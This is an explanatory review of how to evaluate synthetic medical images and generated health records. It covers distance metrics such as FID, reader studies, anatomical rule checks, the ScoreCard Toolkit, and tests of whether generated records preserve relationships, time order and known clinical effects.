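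Konz and colleagues also studied image translation, in which a generator converts one kind of scan into another, such as MRI into CT. They took models trained on real scans of the target kind to outline organs or detect disease, and ran them on the translated scans. If the translation had preserved the anatomy, the models should still work. Lower FRD correlated most strongly with better performance, with an average correlation of −0.43. RadFID was next at −0.36, while the correlation for FID was only −0.17.

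FID can give the best score to poor images. MUNIT had the best FID of six programs that translated MRI scans of the lower spine into CT, but its images had lost much of the bone structure. A model that outlines bone reached a Dice score of 0.10 on them, the lowest of the six. Both FRD and RadFID detected the problem.

Medical features therefore helped in Konz and colleagues' study but did harm in Woodland and colleagues' study. Konz and colleagues looked mainly at whether translation preserved anatomy, and Woodland and colleagues at how realistic new images appeared. Before relying on a medical feature network, developers should test it on the kinds of image and error that concern them.

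### Do the scores predict usefulness?

Developers who want generated images for training need to know which generator will improve their clinical model most. Training a clinical model on each generator's images takes time, and a quicker option is to choose the generator with the lowest FID. Wu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 24 variants of three generators.

Two of the generators made photographs of the back of the eye. The real training set had only 2,616 photographs with signs of glaucoma that called for a referral, and 78,537 without. The researchers trained StyleGAN3, a GAN, on the glaucoma images and saved ten versions as training progressed. They also ran Medfusion, a diffusion model, with seven numbers of denoising steps, from 5 to 250. Each of these 17 variants produced 75,921 glaucoma images, enough to balance the training set. The researchers then trained two kinds of classifier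 on the real and generated images together and tested them on 20,289 real photographs. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of glaucoma cases found with the share of positive results that are correct.

The third generator, a diffusion model called DDPM, made cross-sections of the retina from sketches of its layers. The sketches also served as labels. The researchers again varied the number of steps to get seven variants, each of which produced 200 training images. They trained two networks to outline three layers of the eye and tested them by Dice score on 50 real scans.

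Wu and colleagues calculated seven measures for every variant: FID, KID, CMMD, a version of FID with more careful image resizing, two Fréchet distances (one using CLIP and one using a network trained on retinal images), and Feature Likelihood Divergence. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of variants that are in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

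The seven measures largely agreed. Of the 63 comparisons between two measures, all but one had a tau above 0.5, and 78% had a tau above 0.7. The measures did not agree as well with the clinical models' performance. Because lower distances and higher F1 and Dice scores are better, a perfect measure would have a tau of −1 with these scores, and the worst possible result is 1.

| Generator | Variants | FID of the variants | Task | Tau for FID | Tau for all seven measures |
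|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 | 10 | 17 to 176 | Detecting glaucoma | 0.69 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| Medfusion | 7 | 68 to 149 | Detecting glaucoma | −0.24 | −0.43 to −0.24 |
| DDPM | 7 | 126 to 213 | Outlining layers of the eye | −0.14 | −0.33 to −0.05 |

For StyleGAN3, worse FID was significantly associated with better classifier performance. The tau of 0.69 means that in about 38 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten variants, the variant with the worse FID produced the better classifiers. A developer who chose by FID would have done worse than one who chose at random. Computing FID with the network trained on retinal images hardly changed this, with a tau of 0.64.

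For the two diffusion models, no measure had a significant relationship with performance, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one. With seven variants, tau has to reach about 0.71 in either direction to be significant. Three of the Medfusion variants also had almost the same FID, between 67.8 and 68.9, so their order by FID is largely arbitrary.

The StyleGAN3 result also needs some caution, because the ten variants are training stages of one GAN, not ten independent generators. Tau uses only the order of the results, so it does not show how much the classifiers differed. Wu and colleagues mention reduced variety, too few difficult cases and images that don't match their labels as possible reasons for the reversal, but do not claim to know the cause. Wrong labels were probably not the main problem overall, since a classifier trained on real photographs recognised glaucoma in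 93.2% of the GAN's images. Reduced variety would fit the one-dimensional example, in which the score improves even though a group of patients has disappeared.

### Differences between generators and within one

Wu and colleagues compared only variants of the same generator, and a study of radiomic data suggests that this matters. García-Hidalgo and colleagues (*European Radiology*, June 2026; summarised in OC Academy's *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation*) used three generators to produce tables of radiomic features for 50 public datasets. They calculated five quality measures and checked whether adding the generated data improved a model in simulated external validation.

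Higher quality correlated moderately with greater improvement when the results of all three generators were pooled, but not within any single generator. For example, suppose generator A has an average quality of 90 and raises AUROC by 0.02, B averages 70 and leaves AUROC unchanged, and C averages 50 and lowers it by 0.02. Quality and improvement are then correlated overall, but A may help no more on datasets where it scores 95 than on those where it scores 85. In that case, A's quality score on a new dataset wouldn't help a developer who has already chosen A predict how much it will improve AUROC there. Assuming that a relationship between groups also holds within each group is known as the ecological fallacy.

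The overall correlation is also an unreliable guide to choosing a generator, because it is based on only three generators and may reflect any other difference between them. When García-Hidalgo and colleagues selected generators by quality, the resulting models did worse than models trained only on real data.

An earlier study, *Overcoming data scarcity in radiomics/radiogenomics*, was more encouraging. It used five generators to produce radiomic features for 386 patients with colorectal cancer, to help predict whether their tumours had a mutation in the TP53 gene. The generated features resembled the real ones and improved the prediction. But the test lesions came from the same group of patients as the training data, whereas García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated a move to different data. And one successful example can't show that the resemblance caused the improvement.

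The measures do detect generators that have plainly failed. Konz and colleagues compared an early, visibly poor version of a GAN with its fully trained version on four kinds of scan. FID, KID, RadFID and FRD scores were better for the fully trained version on all four, and CMMD scores were better on all but breast MRI. The measures are therefore useful for noticing that training has gone wrong, but they are not a substitute for training a clinical model. The StyleGAN3 variants in the retinal study also differed enormously in FID, and the ones with poor scores were more useful.

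### Testing whether a difference is real

Statistical tests estimate how often two samples from the same distribution would differ as much as the real and generated images do, which a distance alone does not show. William & Mary's *Making medical images make sense* (2025) describes a test for whether and where the images differ. The test revealed systematic errors in generated functional MRI scans, including areas of the brain that wrongly appeared active. The researchers then designed a mathematical transformation that brought the generated scans closer to the real ones.

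A team led by Virginia Tech published a newer test in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) explains that the test combines statistics with computational topology, the study of features such as connected regions and holes. In a typical topological analysis of an image, researchers raise a brightness threshold step by step and record when each region or hole appears and disappears. This captures how tissue is arranged, which an average over features can miss.

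The team compared generated mammograms with those of real patients at different radiation doses. The goal is for manufacturers to replace some patients in trials of new imaging devices with generated data, a more demanding use than adding images to a training set. Statistician Yulia Gel, one of the developers, says such trials should reach the same conclusions as trials with real people. The test could help by detecting structural differences that might change a conclusion. The team is discussing with the FDA how to adapt the test for evaluating devices before and after they reach the market.

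Passing a statistical test does not prove that two sets are equivalent. A test may miss a serious difference when there are few images, or detect a clinically unimportant one when there are very many. Topological methods can be especially fragile in small samples. *Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data Generated To Augment Small Sample Datasets* (2022) found them unstable on very small datasets, although it studied tables, not images. To claim equivalence, developers need to decide beforehand the largest difference they can accept for the intended use, then show that the true difference is smaller.

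## Checking clinical plausibility with experts and anatomical rules

A generated dataset can do well on all these comparisons and still contain images that could not come from a real patient. *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2025) shows mammograms with several nipples and chest X-rays with pacemakers in impossible places. Developers can look for such errors by asking clinicians to examine the images or by writing rules that software applies to every image. Fewer than a third of published studies ask clinicians to do this.

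### Setting up a reader study

In a reader study, clinicians judge a random sample of generated images mixed with real ones, without knowing which are which. The real images should show the same diseases and go through the same cropping and resizing, or readers may recognise the generated ones by their format. The images must also be large enough to show the disease. Segal, Rubin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Clinical Realism of Synthetic Chest X-Rays*, asked eight radiologists to judge images from an early GAN, but shrank them from 1,024 pixels across to 260 for an online form. The thin line that marks a collapsed lung could easily disappear at that size.

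A visual Turing test asks readers only to tell real images from generated ones, and its result depends on what they know beforehand. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them generated. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of X-rays made by ChatGPT, without knowing the study's purpose. When asked if they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were generated, their mean accuracy in telling them from real ones was 75%, with individuals ranging from 58% to 92%.

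Developers who want an unbiased opinion of image quality should ask experts to rate it before asking them to pick out the generated images. *SurgRFO* (2026), which generated chest X-rays with objects left behind in surgery, used this order. Radiologists gave the real and generated images similar quality ratings, but could pick out some of the generated ones when asked to.

Accuracy on generated images means little without accuracy on real ones, since a reader who calls every image generated will catch all the fakes. The radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study recognised 45% of the generated chest X-rays and accepted 92% of the real ones. They tended to call images real, although 80% were generated, a proportion they had not been told. They did better when comparing pairs. When they saw generated images they had missed next to real X-rays of the same disease, they picked out the generated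 one 79% of the time for one generator and 84% for the other.

Many reader studies are too small to support a claim that readers can't tell real images from generated ones. In *Automated carotid artery atherosclerotic inflammation segmentation in PET using MSR-Net* (2026), five readers each looked at 20 pairs of real and simulated scans of the neck arteries, and told them apart correctly in 54 of 100 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 63%, so the paper concludes only that the readers found no gross discrepancy. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of 50% would take about 400 independent judgements, and more in practice, because judgements by the same reader or of the same image are not independent.

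The readers' specialty seems to matter more than their years of experience. The radiology news article *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, from AuntMinnie, reports on a study in which 182 radiologists classified 30 images. Specialists in the relevant field were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the others. Experience made no significant difference. The study described by RSNA also found no link between experience and accuracy, but specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists.

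### Asking about the disease as well as the realism

Expert reviewers should judge separately whether an image looks real, whether it could come from a patient, and whether it shows the condition on its label (label fidelity). An X-ray labelled "collapsed lung" that shows two healthy lungs may be realistic and plausible, but it would teach a classifier to label healthy lungs as collapsed.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, asked two radiologists to give chest X-rays from three generators separate scores for anatomical realism (1 to 5) and for how well each image matched the written clinical impression used as its prompt (−2 to +2). The researchers also hid a few real X-rays among the generated ones.

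| Source of the X-rays | Realism (1 to 5) | Match with the impression (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | +0.01 |
| CompDiff | 4.17 | +0.47 |
| Real patients | 4.92 | +0.75 |

FairDiffusion's images looked far more realistic than RoentGen-v2's but matched the prompts hardly any better. CompDiff's images matched the prompts significantly better than FairDiffusion's, but the two sets looked about equally realistic, so a developer who had asked only about realism would have seen no reason to prefer CompDiff.

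The real X-rays scored only +0.75 for how well they matched the impression. An impression may mention things that the image doesn't show, and radiologists may disagree with the colleague who wrote it. CompDiff's +0.47 is therefore better than it looks on its own. But the real images appeared only 12 times, so their average is a rough estimate.

The check is stricter when readers describe each image without seeing its label and researchers then compare the descriptions with the labels. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport*, Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues (2026) could also compare readings of generated and real scans, because every generated scan had a real counterpart. Patients usually receive an injection that makes tumours brighter on breast MRI, and the generator predicts the brighter scan from one taken before the injection. Four radiologists described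 the tumours of 40 patients on both versions. Their descriptions of the two versions agreed on the type of lesion in 86% of readings, but on the pattern of brightness inside it in only 69%. When they compared the two versions side by side, the radiologists judged in 30% of assessments that relying on the generated scan would cause a major change in the patient's treatment.

Software can check labels on far more images than radiologists can. Ibrahim and colleagues ran existing classifiers on the generated chest X-rays to see whether they showed five requested findings, including collapsed lung. The average AUROC was 0.754 for CompDiff and 0.720 for FairDiffusion, and the radiologists' scores ranked the two models in the same order. But these classifiers may rely on shortcuts, such as detecting a chest drain instead of the collapsed lung it treats, so radiologists still need to check a sample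 of the images.

### Agreement between readers

Kappa measures how much more often readers agree than they would by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two readers each call half the images real, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 60%, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.2. Perfect agreement gives 1. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two readers.

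Low agreement on whether an image is real can be a sign that the generated images are realistic, because readers who can't tell have to guess. In Wang and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.31 for X-rays generated from text alone and 0.13 for those made by editing a real X-ray, which were also harder to identify as generated. Low agreement on whether an image shows a collapsed lung is a problem, unless readers disagree just as much about real images. Measuring agreement requires several readers to judge the same images. The two radiologists in the CompDiff study made 96 assessments of 92 different sets of images, too little overlap to show how well they agreed.

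Average accuracy can also hide one reader who sees what the others miss. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, four readers trying to identify generated bone scans averaged close to 50% accuracy. On one group of 100 scans, three of them scored between 41% and 47%, but the fourth scored 66%, with a confidence interval well above chance. The generated scans in that group probably had some feature that distinguished them from real ones.

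### What a visual Turing test leaves out

A generator can get a perfect score on a visual Turing test even if every disease label it assigns is wrong. For example, if a generator copied X-rays of healthy people and labeled half of them "collapsed lung", radiologists could not tell its images from real ones, but none of the images would show the disease.

Editing brings a milder form of this problem. In Wang and colleagues' study, radiologists detected 56% of the X-rays generated from text alone, but only 34% of those made by adding a disease to a healthy patient's X-ray. An edit that barely changed the healthy X-ray would be the hardest to detect, even if it failed to add the disease.

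Conversely, images that readers can recognise as generated may still show the disease well enough to be useful. In *Anatomy-Aware Synthesis of Post-Contrast Breast MRI from Pre-Contrast Images* (2026), two readers distinguished real scans from generated ones with 77% and 73% accuracy, but the lesion shapes they recorded did not differ significantly between the real and generated scans. This is weaker evidence than Joshi and colleagues' comparison of individual patients, because two groups can contain the same mix of shapes even if many individual shapes are wrong.

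Generated images that look wrong to experts can still be useful for training. In Segal and colleagues' study, radiologists picked the real X-ray in 71% of pairs, mostly because the generated bones looked wrong. But a classifier trained only on generated X-rays from the same GAN detected all the labelled conditions on real X-rays better than chance. Errors in the ribs may not affect a classifier's ability to detect an enlarged heart.

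The importance of a visible flaw depends on where it is. According to RSNA, generated fractures tend to look unusually clean and often break only one side of the bone. A classifier trained on them might miss the messier fractures that patients have. Experts reviewing the images should therefore say what made them suspicious and mark it on the image.

Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a synthetic appearance can be a warning sign. The more synthetic a scan looked to the radiologists, the more likely they were to think that using it would affect the patient's care, whereas their ratings of image quality had no independent effect. But the same radiologists judged both how synthetic a scan looked and whether it would affect care, and a misplaced tumour could have influenced both judgements.

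### Checking every image by rule

Experts can examine only a small part of a large generated set. If 1% of the images contain an impossible structure, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Software can check every image against an anatomical rule, or rank the images so that experts see the most suspicious ones first.

*Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts*, by scientists at the FDA, describes such a ranking for mammograms. The software traces the outline of the breast and measures how sharply it turns at each point. A normal outline has one sharp turn, at the nipple, so several sharp turns suggest an error. An algorithm learns the usual pattern from real patients and gives each generated image an anomaly score. Three imaging scientists flagged about two thirds of the images that the software ranked most abnormal, 1.5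 to 2 times the rate for those it ranked most normal. The method cannot find errors inside the breast because it analyzes only the outline.

### The ScoreCard Toolkit

FDA scientists have since built a broader set of checks into the ScoreCard Toolkit, free software that follows seven criteria Zamzmi and colleagues proposed. *Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026) presents the toolkit as an aid to expert judgement. The paper does not represent the FDA's official position.

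| Criterion | Meaning | How the toolkit assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | Generated and patient data have similar distributions | Similarity scores for image features |
| Coverage | The generated data contain the variety found in patients | Spread of the features and overlap with patients |
| Constraint | Images respect anatomical and other known limits | Constraint violation rate |
| Completeness | The data include the information the task needs | Share of missing metadata |
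| Consistency | Quality is even across patient groups or over time | Differences in completeness between groups |
| Comprehension | Users can understand how developers made the data | Checklist, without a score |
| Compliance | The data meet privacy, format and other requirements | Not assessed |

The constraint violation rate (CVR) is the share of generated images that break at least one rule. For N images s₁ to s_N and a list of rules c₁ to c_K, the formula is:

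CVR = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ I(sᵢ, cₖ)

I(sᵢ, cₖ) is 1 if image sᵢ breaks rule cₖ and 0 otherwise. The maximum over all the rules is 1 if the image breaks at least one of them.

For example, a developer might check 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs against two rules: no blood vessels may continue past the lung's edge, and every rib must join the spine. If 3% of the images break the vessel rule, 2% break the rib rule and 1% break both, then 3% + 2% − 1% = 4% of the images, or 40, break at least one rule. The 1% is subtracted because adding the first two percentages counts those ten images twice. The combined rate gives a detached rib the same weight as an error that undermines the diagnosis, so developers should report the rate for each rule as well.

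Kahaki and colleagues tried the toolkit on three kinds of image, starting with pathology images, which show stained tissue under a microscope. After fine-tuning, the generator's images aligned well with patients' images (cosine similarity of 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for a coarsely trained version). For individual features, 1% to 5% of values fell outside the range seen in patients, most often for colour and brightness. But 44% of the generated images' metadata was missing, compared with 12% for patients' images. Without details such as age, users can't check whether the images represent different groups of patients equally well.

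For mammography, the toolkit compared two generated sets with images from American patients. Images from a diffusion model trained on Swedish mammograms had a similarity of 0.90, and those from a GAN trained on Vietnamese mammograms had a similarity of 0.78. Because both the generator and the training population differed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

Head CT produced the worst results. The researchers simulated 1,000 scans with a contrast agent in the arteries and 1,000 without it, and compared their mean intensity with that of real scans taken with contrast. Contrast makes arteries brighter, so the simulated scans without it predictably showed almost no overlap with the real ones. But those with contrast did hardly any better, with a similarity of 0.03. All the simulated patients were variations on one digital model of a head, and their intensities covered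 only a narrow part of the real range. The simulated anatomy could still be suitable for some uses, because mean intensity doesn't measure the shape of the arteries.

The pathology result is based on only 16 real images. The generator also used the outlines of cell nuclei in those images, which would make some resemblance likely.

The constraints are also unreliable with so few images, because the toolkit bases them on the range observed in patients. If the limits for a feature are the lowest and highest values among 16 real images, a new real image from the same source has a 2 in 17 chance, or about 12%, of falling outside them. Even with many more patients, such limits can flag rare but real anatomy, such as a heart on the right side of the chest. They can also miss small impossible details, such as blood vessels beyond the edge of a collapsed lung.

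Developers can estimate the false alarm rate by applying the same rules to images from real patients whose data they did not use to set the limits. If 3% of those images break a rule, a rate of 4% among generated images is little cause for concern. Expert readers can then examine the flagged generated images and keep those that are unusual but possible, which may be the most useful for training.

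Kahaki and colleagues set no passing scores, because an acceptable score depends on the kind of image and its intended use. They are still studying whether better scores on any of the criteria lead to better clinical models.

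## Validating generated health records

Errors in generated health records are harder to find than a misplaced pacemaker on a generated X-ray, which is visible at a glance. Each record may look ordinary even when the records as a group misrepresent how drugs, diseases and outcomes are related.

Health records mix several kinds of variable. Age and blood pressure are numbers, smoking status is a category, and each diagnosis is a code that most patients lack. Records also contain measurements repeated over time at irregular intervals. An intensive care unit may measure a patient's blood pressure every hour and liver enzymes once a day, and some patients leave long before others.

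Missing values carry information because doctors usually order a test when they suspect a problem, so a missing result often means that the patient seemed well. A generator that fills every gap, or scatters the gaps at random, removes this information. Nanevski, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *Anonymized but Useful Synthetic Tabular Health Data*, released 745,380 generated hospital records for predicting falls. Of the 44 variables, 23 have missing values, and the researchers report that the pattern of gaps is largely the same as in the real data. Generated records need to match the real data both in the share of values missing from each variable and in the kinds of patients whose values are missing.

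Doctors tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so patients on those drugs may die more often even if the drugs help. Researchers account for this by comparing patients who were equally ill. If generated records keep the higher death rate among treated patients but lose the link between treatment and severity, this comparison no longer removes the bias, and a helpful drug appears harmful.

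### Single variables and pairs

Developers usually start by comparing real and generated records one variable at a time. For numeric variables, they often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 40% of real patients and 45% of generated patients have a systolic blood pressure below 120, and the gap is no larger at any other value, the statistic is 0.05. For categorical variables, they can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the categories' relative frequencies. Both measures are 0 when the distributions are identical.

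The distribution of a single variable, called its marginal distribution, contains no information about how that variable relates to others. In the following example, 400 of 1,000 patients take a blood thinner and 100 of 1,000 have a serious bleed, in both the real and the generated data.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, on the drug | 70 | 330 | 400 |
| Real, not on the drug | 30 | 570 | 600 |
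| Generated, on the drug | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Generated, not on the drug | 60 | 540 | 600 |

Among real patients, 17.5% of those on the drug bleed, compared with 5% of the others, so the risk is 3.5 times as high. Among generated patients, the risk is 10% in both groups. The generated records match every total in the real ones, but they no longer show the drug's main side effect.

Comparing pairs of variables reveals the problem, since the correlation between drug and bleeding falls from 0.20 to 0. However, software often averages the differences over all pairs. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, and if the other 189 match perfectly, the average difference is only 0.001. Developers therefore need to check the worst pairs and the clinically important ones, as well as the average.

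### The joint distribution

Generated records can match the real data on every pair of variables and still get combinations of three or more wrong. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70% in women and lowers it from 50% to 30% in men. If the treated and untreated groups are the same size and each has equal numbers of men and women, half of each group recovers. A generator that made 60% of women and 40% of men recover, whether or not they took the drug, would match every pair of variables but lose both effects.

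Developers can compare all the variables at once by training a classifier to separate real patients' records from generated ones and testing it on records it hasn't seen. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart, but the result is easy to misread. In the bleeding example, even the best possible classifier would reach only 0.54, because most patients don't bleed and their records look much the same in both sets. Conversely, a classifier may reach 1.0 for a trivial reason, such as generated blood pressures with too many decimal places.

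As with images, comparing two groups of real patients helps to interpret the scores. Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*, computed such a baseline by treating the real training records as generated ones. They compared 11 generators on nine datasets, but did not run every generator on every dataset. No generator was best on all three of fidelity, utility and privacy. Those with differential privacy mostly scored best on privacy and worse on the other two. They ran most combinations of generator and dataset only once, so small differences between generators may be due to chance.

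### Time order

A generator can match the real distribution of every variable at every time point and still produce impossible patients. Perkonoja, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation metrics for temporal preservation in synthetic longitudinal patient data*, examined intensive-care records from two published generators. One of them, HALO, which builds on the language model GPT-2, produced body weights with nearly the right average and spread throughout a two-day stay. But each generated patient's weight fluctuated like random noise, while a real patient's weight barely changes in two days.

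Suppose half the patients weigh 60 kg and half weigh 100 kg. If a generator draws a new weight for each patient every hour, the average of 80 kg and the spread stay correct, but many patients gain or lose 40 kg within an hour. A variogram detects this. It shows half the average squared difference between two measurements of the same patient, for each interval between measurements. It should be 0 at every interval, but for the generated patients it is 400, as large as the variance across the whole group.

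The timing of blood pressure readings in HALO's records also differed from the real data. Perkonoja and colleagues scored how closely the hours of each patient's readings matched those in the real data. HALO scored 0.69 out of 1, compared with 0.95 between two samples of real patients. Both generators also made errors with rare categories. HALO added a coma scale category that was absent from its training data, and the other generator omitted one of the categories for oxygen supply.

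Many studies don't formally assess whether generated records are clinically realistic. *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, a systematic review, found that 56% of studies included a structured assessment of clinical realism, such as asking clinicians whether a sequence of diagnoses and treatments made sense. *SynEHR* (2026), which uses language models to generate series of visits, bases its main fidelity results on how well the model predicts individual codes, but a model can do this well and still generate an implausible history.

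### Subgroups and known effects

An average can also hide errors in particular groups of patients. In the generated fall-risk records from Nanevski and colleagues, 0.98% of patients fell, close to the real rate of 1.12%. Among patients in their eighties, who need the prediction most, the generated rate was 2.27% instead of 3.04%, a quarter too low. The real data also include 222 records of patients aged 110 to 120, which are almost certainly recording errors, and the generator reproduced the problem, creating 381 such records.

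Developers can always find some subgroups and measures on which their generator does well if they have enough to choose from. *Differentially Private and Fairness-Audited Score Diffusion for Irregular Longitudinal Health Records* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the groups, the outcome and the measures before comparing methods.

For research on treatments or risk factors, the most direct check is to repeat an analysis whose result in the real data is known. Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Should we synthesize more than we need*, ask four questions about the estimate from the generated data:

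- Does it lie within the 95% confidence interval of the real estimate?
- Does it have the same direction and statistical significance?
- Is the difference between the two estimates small enough to be due to chance?
- How much do the two confidence intervals overlap?

The researchers generate ten datasets and combine the results, because a confidence interval from one dataset ignores the randomness of the generator. *OncoSynth* (2026), which generates data on cancer patients, also tests for the problem of treatment and severity by assessing separately whether the generated data preserve how doctors assign treatments and how treatments relate to outcomes.

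### A test with a known answer

In *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (June 2026), Kuo, Gallego and Jorm applied several of these checks to four generators. Their "real" data, which describe the risk of cardiovascular disease in 50,000 adults, were simulated from a diagram of causes and effects with numbers based on Australian health statistics. The researchers therefore knew how the variables were related.

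All four generators reproduced the marginal distributions, as judged from plots, but none also preserved the subgroups, effect estimates and relationships between variables.

| Data | Hazard ratio for ex-smokers | Calibration error in five deprivation groups | Wrong links between variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.44 | 0.04 to 0.08 | Reference |
| GAN | 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 18 |
| GAN with autoencoder | 2.32 | 0.58 to 0.99 | 26 |
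| Diffusion model | 23.68 | 0.22 to 0.80 | 32 |
| Masked model | 1.31 | 0.04 to 0.45 | 16 |

A hazard ratio of 1.44 means ex-smokers have heart attacks and similar events at 1.44 times the rate of non-smokers, other things being equal. To measure calibration error, the researchers trained a risk model on each dataset and applied it to the original data. An error of 0.2 means events were about 20% more or less frequent than predicted. An algorithm also searched each dataset for links between variables, and the last column counts the pairs of variables whose link was missing, extra or reversed compared with the original data.

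In the GAN's data, having smoked appears to protect people. The overall calibration error for the GAN's data was still only 0.048, slightly lower than the 0.065 for the original data. But the error was at least 0.15 in every deprivation group, so the overall figure is probably low because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The masked model's data came closest to the original data on most measures. The model starts from reference records and repeatedly replaces parts of them. This may explain the resemblance, and it makes privacy checks such as membership inference more important. But in its data, the second least deprived group had a 25% lower risk than the least deprived group, while the original data show almost no difference. More than half of the links between variables in its data were spurious.

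The finding that all four generators matched the marginal distributions is overstated. In the diffusion model's data, the median age was at least 10 years too high in every deprivation group, so the overall age distribution must have been wrong too. That model did so badly that the problem may be with this version rather than with diffusion models in general. The study also used only one dataset, and real records have complications that a simulation leaves out.

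### Good predictions from flawed records

*High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* (Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers trained a generator on 80% of the records of 908,673 diabetes patients in Andalusia and used it to generate 800,000 patients at a time. About 12% of the generated patients were unusable, often because they had no diabetes diagnosis. The researchers then trained a model on the rest to predict who would develop chronic kidney disease. On real patients, it reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for a model trained on real data.

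Ortuño and colleagues consider this drop of 4.1% acceptable, citing a proposed limit of 5%. The percentage understates the loss, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. The model's margin over chance fell from 0.23 to 0.20, or by 13%. Still, the generated data clearly retained most of what the task required. The two models also ranked the predictors in a similar order of importance.

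This result is compatible with that of Kuo and colleagues, because a good AUROC requires only the right ranking of patients. If the generated data doubled every coefficient in a risk model, the AUROC would not change, but a hazard ratio of 1.5 would become 2.25. A researcher deciding which patients to examine first would hardly notice, but one estimating how much smoking raises the risk would get the wrong answer.

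Prediction also relies mostly on common conditions, which generators learn best. The Andalusian data, however, contained too many women, and errors in prevalence rose sharply for diagnoses that affect fewer than 5% of patients. For some pairs of rare conditions, the correlation had the wrong sign.

In the real data, women receive new diagnoses more often than men in early adulthood and old age, and less often in middle age. Of five datasets from the same generator, some followed this pattern and others fluctuated implausibly. The dataset that best preserved the associations between pairs of variables had the worst age pattern, so a developer who chose by the usual fidelity scores could have picked it.

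Adding the generated patients to the real ones did not improve the kidney model, probably because the real cohort was already so large.

### Comparing a simulator with real care

Synthea generates patient histories from rules and has no training patients to copy, so its errors come from the rules. In *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019) tested an early version that covered 38 conditions. For 1.2 million simulated residents of Massachusetts, they calculated four measures that health authorities use to judge the quality of care.

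| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for colorectal cancer | 68.7% | 77.3% |
| Death within 30 days of admission for chronic lung disease | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% |
| High blood pressure brought under control | 0% | 74.5% |

Synthea did reasonably well on screening, a service that patients either receive or don't, though the paper's abstract gives a lower rate of 63%. It did badly on patients' outcomes after treatment. None of the 241,311 simulated patients with high blood pressure got it under control, so a clinical model trained on these records would learn that treatment never works. The zero complications for joint replacements come from only 207 operations, but at the real rate there would have been about six, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.2%. The lung disease figure is less certain because it is based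 on three deaths among 409 admissions, and a broader definition gave a rate of around 5%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the assumption that doctors always follow clinical guidelines. Real doctors often depart from them, and quality measures exist to detect this. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* reports that Synthea's developers had also found errors, including in the age at diagnosis and survival of patients with type 2 diabetes.

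Some later projects have adapted the rules or made more modest claims. *Synthetic data within a common data model for artificial intelligence applications* describes a new pregnancy module that researchers used to simulate 10,637 pregnant women, consistent with Colombia's census. *Innovative digital twin framework for early risk detection and personalized perinatal healthcare* used Synthea patients only to test whether software could process the data, and states that these simulated patients are not evidence of clinical validity.

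### Matching only what the task needs

If flawed records can train a useful model, developers may not need to reproduce every feature of real records. *Fidelity-agnostic synthetic data generation improves utility while retaining privacy* (Achterberg, Haas and colleagues, 2025) argues that generated records need to resemble real ones only in the ways that matter for their intended use. Any further resemblance doesn't help with the task and may help an attacker identify patients.

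The method first trains a neural network on the real data to predict an outcome such as heart disease. The network's last layer before the prediction condenses each record into a list of numbers that keeps mainly what is useful for that prediction. A generator then learns to produce new lists of this kind, and another network turns them into complete records.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets. On a dataset about university students, a classifier could separate real from generated records almost perfectly (AUROC 0.983). Yet a linear model trained on the generated records predicted graduation as well as one trained on real records (0.919 and 0.910). Across all four datasets, the method ranked significantly higher on utility than the four other generators, with no significant difference in privacy.

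The evidence is weaker for medicine. The only medical dataset had 303 patients. A linear model trained on the generated records scored 0.774, compared with 0.909 when trained on real data and 0.812 when trained on records from the best of the other generators.

The main objection is that people who receive a dataset use it for purposes other than the one it was generated for. If a hospital generates records for predicting kidney disease, the method may discard the link between a blood thinner and bleeding. A researcher who later uses those records to study the drug's safety would then find no bleeding risk. Achterberg and colleagues found that their generated data were especially poor for predicting variables the method had neglected, and they advise against the method when the later tasks are unknown.

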